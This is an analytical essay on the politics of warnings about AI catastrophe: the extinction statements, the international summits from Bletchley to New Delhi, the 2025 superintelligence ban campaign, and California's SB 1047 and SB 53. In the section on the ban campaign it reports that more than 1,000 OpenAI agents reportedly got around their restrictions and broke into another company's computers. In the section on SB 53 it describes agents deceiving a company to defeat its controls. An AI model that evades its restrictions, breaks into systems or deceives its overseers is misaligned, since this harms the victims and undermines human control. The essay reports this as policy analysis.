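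The subject itself also gives the AI companies an advantage. A warning of extinction draws a huge audience, but few people in it can judge how a future system might escape control, and those best able to do so often work for the companies. Going public can therefore enlarge the audience without enlarging the group with authority to speak. Schattschneider did not discuss this kind of widening, which resembles containment.

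The Los Angeles Times (2023) raised the more cynical possibility that the statement was a marketing ploy. Warning the public that a product might one day end civilization does imply that the product is impressive. But Meta had as much to sell as the other companies, and its leaders did not sign. OpenAI already had the most talked-about product in the world and had little need for more publicity.

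A wish to influence the rules best fits the companies' record, because it explains both their public appeals in 2023 and their later resistance to specific bills. It does not explain the academics, whose motives look more like those of Berg's committee in 1974. The one-sentence May statement was so general that people with opposite plans could sign it.

### Whether extinction talk crowds out present harms

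Many researchers in AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as biased hiring software, saw the warnings as a distraction. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in Scientific American in 2023 that society should focus on real harm instead of "end-of-humanity hype". Bender's position was particularly awkward for the pause campaign because the first work cited in the letter's footnotes was a paper she had co-written. The editors of Nature made a similar argument that June, urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* is a reply to that editorial.

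The dispute between people concerned with AI's near-term problems and those concerned with its long-term ones predated ChatGPT. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) had described a loose split between the two camps. It warned that if each treated policymakers' attention as a fixed quantity, officials would come to see two interest groups instead of one community of experts. It cited the example of nanotechnology, where a public feud in 2003 left outsiders with a caricature of the field. The paper proposed that the two camps agree on particular policies without settling why they supported them.

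Not all AI researchers shared the signers' concern. A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 researchers, and Karanam concluded in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that they mostly were not.

The objection depends on a testable claim about attention. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. One group read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that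 they would differ in subject but not in tone.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The existential headlines did what one would expect, raising the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If those headlines also distracted people, ratings of *immediate* harms should have fallen compared with the control group:

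| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

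Only one of the seven effects is negative. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after adjustment for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the larger third study. Respondents in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. These results are evidence against the distraction objection as a claim about what ordinary people worry about.

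The critics, though, were mostly making a claim about how officials use their time. A reader can worry about two things at once, but a summit has room for only so many sessions and a legislative committee can hold only so many hearings. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions just after people had read some headlines, which is weak evidence of how officials divide their time. The control group also read nothing, so part of any effect could come from reading about AI in general.

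In another experiment, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. The extinction theme performed worst and messages about jobs and children performed best, which is a different problem for the people who gave the warnings. The researchers' organizations work on how to engage the public in AI governance, so they had a stake in the result. Still, it fits Cobb and Elder's view that an issue spreads when people can see how it affects them, since people apparently don't feel that extinction would affect them, even though it would affect everyone.

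### How the warnings changed British policy

British officials responded more strongly than the public did. In March 2023 the government's policy paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* had left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law. By November Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had set up a team of researchers to examine the most advanced models, turned it into a permanent AI Safety Institute and invited other governments to a summit on AI safety.

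In *Generative AI, generating crisis*, Cheung (2025) draws on research into how ideas shape policy and finds that Britain changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis and the framing of AI as a threat to humanity. Companies and experts who could define the danger thus gained influence over policy before any election or vote in Parliament. A study of one country cannot fully separate the effect of the framing from the effect of events, since ChatGPT would have put pressure on ministers even if nobody had mentioned extinction. But the response closely matched the framing. The new institute tested powerful models for dangerous abilities, which is a sensible answer to fears of catastrophe but not to complaints about biased software.

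In an earlier essay, *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest*, Cheung (2024) warned that officials who regulate in the name of the public need to be clear about who that public is. The everyday concerns Cheung found were lost jobs, students cheating and the effects on the press and film industries. These had much less influence on the summit that autumn.

### Four summits

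Sunak's AI Safety Summit brought between 100 and 150 guests to Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking center, on November 1 and 2, 2023. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union recognized that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States and China signed it. More than 100 trade unions and campaign groups complained in an open letter that the summit had marginalized the communities and workers most affected by AI.

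Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, said in London on the first day that the existential threats were profound, but that other threats were already causing harm and "to many people, also feel existential". The AI Now Institute reads the speech as a counterpoint to Sunak's agenda. The speech is some of the best evidence for the distraction objection, because a senior official evidently thought that present harms needed a separate platform. Ulnicane's *Governance fix?* examines how officials framed the issue at Bletchley and in parallel work by the G7 group of rich democracies and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). These were the first international initiatives devoted to generative AI, so their choice of subject mattered for later ones.

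Hosts then broadened the subject at each meeting:

| Summit | Date | Main text | Who endorsed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
| AI Seoul Summit | May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | 10 countries and the EU |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI for People and the Planet | About 60 countries and organizations, including China but not the US or UK |
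| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 86 countries and two organizations, including the US, UK and China |

At Seoul, which Britain co-hosted, leaders met online and added innovation and inclusivity to safety as official themes. The meeting still produced the most specific safety promises of the series. Sixteen companies, including one from China, agreed to publish frameworks defining the risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. The promises were voluntary, and each company would set its own limits.

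In Paris the French government hosted more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. The summit's closing statement covered access to AI, jobs, energy use and cultural diversity, and gave little space to catastrophic risk. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President J.D. Vance told the delegates that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. A British government spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a missed opportunity.

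India opened up the event further by combining the New Delhi summit with a trade expo, and organizers expected about 250,000 visitors. The summit's declaration drew the broadest support of the series, and the United States signed again, but the text contained voluntary initiatives and no concrete commitments. Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, told the meeting that his government totally rejected global governance of AI, a position that signing the declaration evidently did not contradict.

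The summits thus grew from a small invited group to a crowd, while their promises about catastrophic risk became vaguer. Schattschneider's theory allows for this, because many of the governments that joined after Bletchley wanted affordable access to AI more than limits on a technology they did not yet have. The hosts' choices of title and agenda also contributed, as did the change of American government between Seoul and Paris. Even at a summit as small as Bletchley, the host would have struggled to get Vance to sign a text about safety.

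Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The US institute dropped "Safety" from its name four months later. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the British institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and child sexual abuse material, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers kept the catastrophic risks and dropped bias, the subject on this list that ethics researchers cared about most. Present harms lost their place here because of a turn toward national security rather than talk about extinction.

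Specialists also continued work on the International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley. Led by Bengio, it reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to reduce them. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, and full editions came out shortly before Paris and New Delhi. About 100 experts contribute, and about 30 countries, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD nominate members to an advisory panel. The report summarizes the evidence and makes no policy recommendations, so politicians who disagree about regulation can all accept it, which may help to explain how the project outlasted the political agreement that started it.

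The United Nations has since set up its own scientific panel. In June 2026, according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*, that panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm" and was outpacing governments' ability to adapt. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in the series, in Geneva in 2027.

### The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

As governments lost interest in warnings about extinction, campaigners took them to a larger public. In September 2025, Hinton, former Irish president Mary Robinson, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and others signed a letter asking governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Semafor compared the long series of such appeals to "experts screaming into the void".

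A month later, on October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute launched a statement about superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing such AI until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

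The second condition, public consent, was new. The 2023 pause letter had called for independent experts to write and audit the rules, so the decision to resume would have rested largely on technical judgment. Under the 2025 statement, the public could refuse a system even if scientists unanimously declared it safe. The statement does not specify how public consent would be measured, whether by opinion polls, an election or a vote in a legislature, or in which countries. Russell, who signed, described the statement as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures, a description that fits the scientific condition better than the public one.

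The choice of signers matched the wider appeal. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) led with the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The institute's announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), also names Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, evangelical leaders, an adviser to the pope and five Nobel laureates. It lists no head of a leading AI company. Executives had joined the scientists in May 2023, but the new text called for a ban that would stop their companies from developing superintelligence.

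The institute released a national poll at the same time. Of the Americans surveyed, 64% thought that superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark used the 5% figure to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not support that, because the 95% includes people who were undecided or wanted moderate regulation. But it does show that the campaigners were following Kollman's advice by appealing to the public on a point that already had majority support.

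The Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 signatures on the 2025 statement soon after its launch, and the Future of Life Institute later showed 134,015, over four times as many as the pause letter had. On September 8, 2026, about eleven months after the launch, the British member of parliament Alex Sobel introduced what the campaigner Andrea Miotti calls the world's first bill to prohibit superintelligence. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* cites the 2025 statement as evidence of momentum behind a ban. Time covered the British and American bills together in Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

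In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Their bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. The ban goes further than the 2025 statement because neither scientific consensus nor public consent would lift it. Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill in their own names, so the disagreement was no longer simply between companies and outsiders.

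It is hard to establish how much of this came from the statement, because there were more immediate causes in the summer of 2026. According to NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026), Sanders cited an incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents reportedly got around their restrictions and broke into another company's computers. He also quoted a July warning from over 1,000 scientists at the top AI companies that development could accelerate beyond human control. Miotti gives much of the credit for lawmakers' sudden interest to the resignation of an Anthropic engineer, who said colleagues believed superintelligence could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The statement probably mattered because it gave legislators a ready-made demand when these events caught their attention.

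The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI responded by calling for "pacing", or slower development, which let them acknowledge the public's fear while opposing a ban. Miotti dismisses pacing as useless against the threat of extinction. Vice President Vance, who had mocked hand-wringing in Paris, now told AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". At the United Nations in September, world leaders also called for pacing and coordination. The Future of Life Institute welcomed their calls but pressed for practical solutions.

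None of this had produced a ban by late 2026. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reported after the November midterm elections that the Senate and House versions of the Sanders–Casar bill were both still in committee. Democrats had just won control of both chambers, and Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona was calling for a pause, a regulator and a permanent ban. The bill's pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The 2023 letter had set its limit at GPT-4, which by outside estimates took about twice that many.

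## California's frontier AI bills, SB 1047 and SB 53

The safety promises that sixteen companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 had no legal force. That same month the California Senate passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made the largest developers accountable to the state for how they guarded against catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, asked a group of academics for advice, and a year later signed a milder law, SB 53. The same senator wrote both bills, and both aimed at the same few companies, so comparing the texts shows fairly precisely what had to change before Newsom would sign.

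### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 with the backing of three outside sponsors. They were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence statement on extinction a year earlier; Encode Justice, a youth campaign; and Economic Security California Action, a progressive nonprofit. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, which relied on anonymous supporters of the bill, the nonprofit contributed the idea of CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and others who could not afford their own.

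The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if training it took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, about five times what outsiders estimate for GPT-4, and the computing cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, meaning training it further on extra data, if the fine-tuning took at least 3×10<sup>25</sup> operations and cost more than $10 million.

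SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

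SB 1047 would have required developers to take several steps before training a covered model: protect it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly and write a safety protocol. Before release, they would have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Each year, an outside auditor would have checked compliance and a senior officer would have signed a statement on it. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters would have had to verify their customers' identities.

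SB 1047 held developers to "reasonable care", the standard courts apply in ordinary negligence cases. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) argued that developers already owed such care, so the bill mostly clarified what it meant for them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) disagreed in a letter to Wiener, because contracts between software companies and their users often bar negligence claims over purely financial losses. That objection is fair for business customers but applies less to victims of a biological attack, who would have signed no contract and would have lost more than money.

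### Opponents bring in start-ups and Congress

Developers who opposed SB 1047 began with an advantage because no rule existed. But the Senate passed the bill 32–1, according to Fortune (2024), and the opponents soon seemed about to lose the policy they were defending, like the shopkeepers in the fight over Internet taxes. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on August 7 that she had not expected the bill to move quickly and now felt obliged to comment. In the letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she urged legislators to set the bill aside for further study.

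Opponents of SB 1047 responded by drawing more people into the dispute. Andreessen Horowitz launched a website, stopsb1047.com, which offered voters a form letter to send to their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The Markup (2024) reported that more than 130 start-up founders and Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains start-ups, signed a letter saying the bill's vague language could "kill California tech". Meta and Google also sent letters.

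The opponents also changed what the fight was about. Wiener presented the bill as being about a few very rich companies and a few terrible outcomes. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose work helped to start the current era of AI, argued in an article that it would hurt "little tech", universities and open-source software (Li 2024). Her company had money from Andreessen Horowitz, which the article did not disclose, as Lovely pointed out in *Lies and deception*. Very few firms could train a model that the bill covered, but thousands of students and small companies used models that large firms had released for free. Describing the bill as a threat to free models therefore gave a much larger group a reason to oppose it.

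Li and Lofgren also objected that the bill ignored present harms such as bias and deepfakes. Lofgren called its subject "hypothetical existential risks". This was the distraction argument from 2023, now directed at a legislature. The record in Sacramento does not support it very well. Legislators worked on deepfakes and catastrophic risks in the same session, and Newsom signed 17 bills on specific problems with generative AI in 2024, according to KQED's *California Blinks*.

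Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* reported that eight California Democrats in Congress, who had no vote on SB 1047, asked Newsom to veto it before the Assembly had voted. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", KQED reported. Politico noted that Wiener might one day run against Pelosi's daughter for Pelosi's House seat, but Pelosi told KQED that her view had nothing to do with elections.

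OpenAI wrote that it supported the intent behind some of SB 1047's provisions but that the federal government, not the states, should regulate the most powerful models. In Schattschneider's account, the losing side in a conflict also appeals to higher levels of government, but it does so hoping they will act. For the bill's opponents, federal inaction was enough, and by the time of the veto no congressional committee had approved anything of comparable scope. Their appeal to the federal government fits the idea that each side looks for the friendliest venue better than the idea that losers try to draw more people into the conflict.

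### Kill switches, perjury and start-ups

Y Combinator's letter opposing SB 1047 claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Until mid-August the bill required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, as the legislative digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) confirm. But perjury in California means stating something one knows to be false, so an honest mistake about a model's behavior would not qualify. Andreessen Horowitz's letter conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about this and made a better argument. It argued that officers would have to swear to judgments about risks that nobody could measure, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the certificates useless. Brookings mentions a warning that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the provision. The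 venture capital trade group's claim was closer to the bill's text than Y Combinator's. NVCA's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) warned of possible prison for "misrepresenting a model's capabilities", but did not mention that the misrepresentation had to be deliberate.

The claim about a "kill switch" had a stronger basis. Li wrote that the shutdown requirement would devastate open-source development, since programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone might delete. A June amendment had limited the requirement for copies and modified versions to those "controlled by a developer". But as Andreessen Horowitz noted, the phrase "a covered model" in the same definition had no such limit. Brookings agreed that the wording was ambiguous. The final text added the limit there too, so a company would not have had to shut down copies that other people had already downloaded.

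Lofgren worried that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model whose developer could turn it off. Any company that runs a model on its own servers can already do that. The bill would have affected open models mainly through its duty of care. Brookings notes that determined users can strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might find it careless to release a dangerous model openly. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported Wiener's reply that the bill encouraged developers to reduce risks early without unduly burdening people who used open models.

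The weakest claim was that the bill covered start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that young companies routinely spent more than $100 million on training, but its evidence was that some had *raised* that much from investors. The firm also counted three existing models above 3×10<sup>25</sup> operations: Google's Gemini Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 and probably GPT-4. But that was the bill's threshold for fine-tuning a model it already covered. The threshold for new models, such as these three, was 10<sup>26</sup>.

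The firm's point about growth was better. It cited an estimate that the computing power used in training grows 4.1-fold each year. At that rate the time needed to get from 3×10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> operations is

$$\frac{\ln(10/3)}{\ln 4.1} \approx 0.85 \text{ years},$$

or about ten months. Many more models would soon have passed the computing limit. They would still have had to pass the $100 million limit, however, which the state agency could not lower. A cheaper chip makes 10<sup>26</sup> operations affordable to a smaller company, but it does nothing to bring that company's bill up to $100 million.

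### The August amendments

The criticism changed the bill even where it was wrong. On August 15, as the bill passed the Assembly's appropriations committee, Wiener accepted a long list of amendments. The list in Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the sponsors, includes these:

- The penalty of perjury disappeared.
- A planned new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, also disappeared, and an existing agency took over its main tasks under a nine-member board.
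- Developers had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm instead of giving "reasonable assurance" against it. Opponents had read the old phrase as a demand for proof, although the bill specifically said that it did not mean certainty.
- Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a model had no obligations, and no agency could change that figure.
- The state could collect civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

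Brookings considered the last change the most significant and wrote that it greatly reduced the bill's protective power. Anthropic had requested the change, having initially offered to support the bill only if it was amended. Brookings wrote that the change stopped the attorney general from suing before harm was imminent. The final text is a little less drastic. It applies this limit to penalties but still lets the attorney general ask a court to order a developer to comply.

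After the amendments, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on August 21 that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain. In a second letter, sent to the Assembly speaker four days after the changes, House Science Committee Democrats said they appreciated the improvements but still saw substantial problems with the bill's basic construction. Gary Marcus, the psychologist who had testified beside Altman in 2023, told KQED that the bill had become so weak that its value was mostly symbolic.

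### Supporters bring in actors, employees and polls

Wiener's side, whose best-known experts were Hinton and Bengio, also recruited supporters from outside the field. SAG-AFTRA, the union of film and television performers, endorsed the bill, and Encode Justice signed up more than 100 of the union's members. More than 100 researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic also came out in favor, so the companies' staff were now on both sides. Elon Musk endorsed the bill in August, calling it "a tough call", which made it harder to portray the bill as the work of people who disliked technology.

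The newcomers did not all want the same thing. Astral Codex Ten observed that the union's letter to Newsom was mostly about AI copying performers' voices and taking their jobs. Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill, complained that some of the actors dismissed catastrophic risk altogether and liked anything that would hurt AI. Cobb and Elder would predict a large coalition formed this way, since losing a job is easier to picture than a pandemic designed with a computer. The coalition also left the sponsors with allies who had little interest in the details of a safety protocol.

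Opponents released a survey that described the bill in hostile terms. Supporters then worked with opponents to write a neutrally worded poll, which found that Californians favored the bill by 62% to 25%. On Kollman's account, a majority that large gave supporters reason to go public. But the poll measured which side people preferred, not how much they cared, and few voters were likely to punish a governor over the bill.

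The Assembly passed the bill 49–15 on August 28, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, published by Scott Wiener's office. The Senate agreed to the final version 29–9 the next day.

### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom had a month to decide on SB 1047. Because a governor can ignore a majority, drawing more people into the debate would not necessarily strengthen either side. Newsom heard from industry lobbyists on both sides, members of Congress and Hollywood celebrities before vetoing the bill on September 29, 2024.

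In the veto message for SB 1047, Newsom (2024) wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, and that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did nothing. But Newsom objected to the bill's design. Covering only the largest models might give people "a false sense of security", Newsom argued, because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions - so long as a large system deploys it". Finally, Newsom wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

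Newsom's objection that the bill ignored small models was odd, since opponents had argued all summer that it would reach too many small developers. Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone had opposed the bill for exempting small models. A more generous interpretation is that Newsom wanted to regulate uses of AI instead of models. That works for a company that sells legal software, but a terrorist group that modifies a model will not follow California's rules, which is why the bill put duties on the developer. Newsom's demand for evidence is harder to dismiss. Lofgren had also pointed out that nobody yet had standard tests for whether a model could cause critical harm. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener replied that leading AI experts had helped write the bill and that the governor's office could have raised its concerns while there was still time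 to change it.

Supporters suspected other motives. Astral Codex Ten named Ron Conway, an investor who had given $200,000 to the campaign against Newsom's recall in 2021 and had apparently lobbied against the bill. Nothing in the public record proves that Conway's influence decided the veto. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, told KQED that officials without technical knowledge had heard many people in the industry call the bill dangerous, so a veto may have seemed the safer choice. The fight over SB 1047 was intense, but mostly among people who already followed AI, so Culpepper's point about quiet politics may explain why the industry's expertise still counted for so much.

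Overriding the veto required two-thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill had passed with 29 votes in the Senate and 49 in the Assembly, and the legislature let the veto stand.

### A panel led by an opponent

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of researchers would help develop new safeguards. Fortune (2024) described it as a task force led by Li. Li eventually shared leadership of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who runs the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computer scientist and dean at Berkeley.

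In 1976, Cambridge's city manager gave the recombinant DNA dispute to residents instead of scientists. Newsom did the opposite, giving the leading role to Li, a scientist who had campaigned against the bill. But Li had written that she was not against regulation and had offered to work with Wiener on a better bill. The bill's other opponents would also find it harder to call a law based on her group's advice ignorant.

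The group published its final report in June 2025. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* found that the report strongly emphasized transparency and reporting, and in July Wiener rewrote a new bill, SB 53, to include the report's ideas. Two of SB 53's sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, had also sponsored SB 1047, and the Secure AI Project joined them, according to the California Legislature's floor analysis (2025). A California Assembly committee analysis repeated the International AI Safety Report's warning that acting on limited evidence might prove unnecessary, while waiting for better evidence might leave society unprepared.

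The Senate gave SB 53 final approval on September 13 by a vote of 29–8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and called it a blueprint for other states. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

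### The two texts compared

*SB 53* (2025), from the legislative tracker GovBuddy, reproduces the law as Newsom signed it. The table compares that text with the final version of SB 1047.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost above $100 million, or do very large fine-tuning | Those that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
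| Harm in question | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care; no release if the risk is unreasonable; state may seek damages | No duty of care, no limit on release, no damages |
| Testing | Tests before release, with repeatable records; yearly outside audit | Company publishes and follows its own framework and summarizes its risk assessments; no required audit |
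| Shutdown | Ability to shut down training and all copies the developer controls | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including theft of a model or the failure of key controls, if these raise the risk of critical harm | Within 15 days, mostly after death or injury; within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents |
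| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30%, after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no need to show harm |

Most of the SB 1047 provisions missing from SB 53 could have stopped a company from doing something or made it pay for the consequences. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $100 million under SB 1047 to $1 million under SB 53. SB 53 keeps "due care" only in its introductory findings, where legislators state that public safety "will depend in part" on developers taking it.

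Some parts of SB 53 go further than the vetoed bill. A large developer that breaks its own safety framework can face a penalty even if nobody is hurt, whereas the amended SB 1047 allowed penalties only after harm or an imminent threat. This in effect makes the kind of promise companies made at Seoul enforceable in California. But each company writes its own framework and can revise it, as long as it publishes the new version with reasons within 30 days, and the threat of a penalty gives it a reason to promise less. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their most powerful models internally. If a safety employee shows that making a report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway.

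SB 53 also kept CalCompute and some protection for whistleblowers from SB 1047. Lofgren had supported both ideas in 2024 while opposing the rest of that bill. SB 53 overrides any new city or county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so critics of AI in Berkeley or San Francisco cannot win local rules on that risk the way critics of gene splicing won them in Cambridge.

### Containment or expertise

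On one reading, this is a clear case of issue containment. SB 1047 was popular and passed both houses. The governor vetoed it, referred the question to a small group of experts whose leaders included one of the bill's best-known critics, and later signed a law without liability, audits or a shutdown requirement. The mismatch between Newsom's stated reasons and the later law supports this reading. His veto message criticized SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, but SB 53 kept the same 10<sup>26</sup> threshold and reserved its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models might become dangerous and that new laws might then be necessary. If the omission of smaller models had been the real reason for the veto, the later law should have covered more of them.

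The other reading is that the experts made a law possible. The final Senate votes on the two bills were 29–9 and 29–8, so support in the legislature had hardly changed. Governor Newsom's position had changed, and the report gave him a basis for signing that the 2024 campaign had not provided. The report's emphasis on transparency also explains some of SB 53's omissions. A government that lacks good tests for dangerous models can reasonably start by requiring companies to disclose what they know. Ball had suggested a similar approach after the veto, breaking SB 1047 into smaller pieces such as audits, transparency and whistleblower protection, and the last two became law.

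The readings are hard to separate because the report was not the only thing that changed that year. In a release that also covered the working group's report, Scott Wiener's office pointed to the companies' own findings of worrying jumps in what their models could do. His office had made voluntary commitments the basis of the new bill. Congress had still passed nothing. It seems clear that the public campaign of 2024 did not frighten the industry into accepting more. The next bill came from the same senator and was much gentler, although some supporters had warned after the veto that unions and critics of big technology companies would write a far harsher one.

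I think expertise determined whether California got a law, but the strength of that law depended on the balance of power. The evidence for transparency did not require dropping the duty of care, and those who gained most from dropping it had held the advantage from the start.

### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and its design makes the first year hard to judge. The state's Office of Emergency Services collects the incident reports, which the public cannot request under California's open records law. The office does not have to publish its first anonymized summary until January 2027, and the attorney general has the same deadline for summarizing whistleblower reports. Outsiders can read the companies' frameworks and the reports they publish with each new model, but the leading developers were already publishing such documents voluntarily, and the law accepts a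 company's existing model documentation if it contains the required information. Publication in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the law changed anyone's behavior.

SB 53's definition of a reportable incident shows the law's limits. Senator Sanders cited a reported break-in by OpenAI agents. SB 1047 would probably have required the company to report that episode within 72 hours if it had clearly raised the risk of a critical harm, because the bill's list of incidents included a model acting on its own without a user's request. If nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, SB 53 would require a report only if the agents had deceived the company to defeat its controls, outside a test, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

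California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. Any change will have to fit with federal policy, because SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with federal law, and federal officials have been trying to override state AI laws of this kind.

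## Europe's rules for general-purpose AI and the bodies that wrote the details

SB 53 lets each large developer write its own safety framework. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, instead gives developers binding duties, but legislators left other bodies to settle what those duties meant in practice. The European Commission proposes EU laws, and the directly elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, negotiate the final text. After they agreed on the AI Act, much of the argument moved to a group of appointed experts and a standards committee whose membership is confidential.

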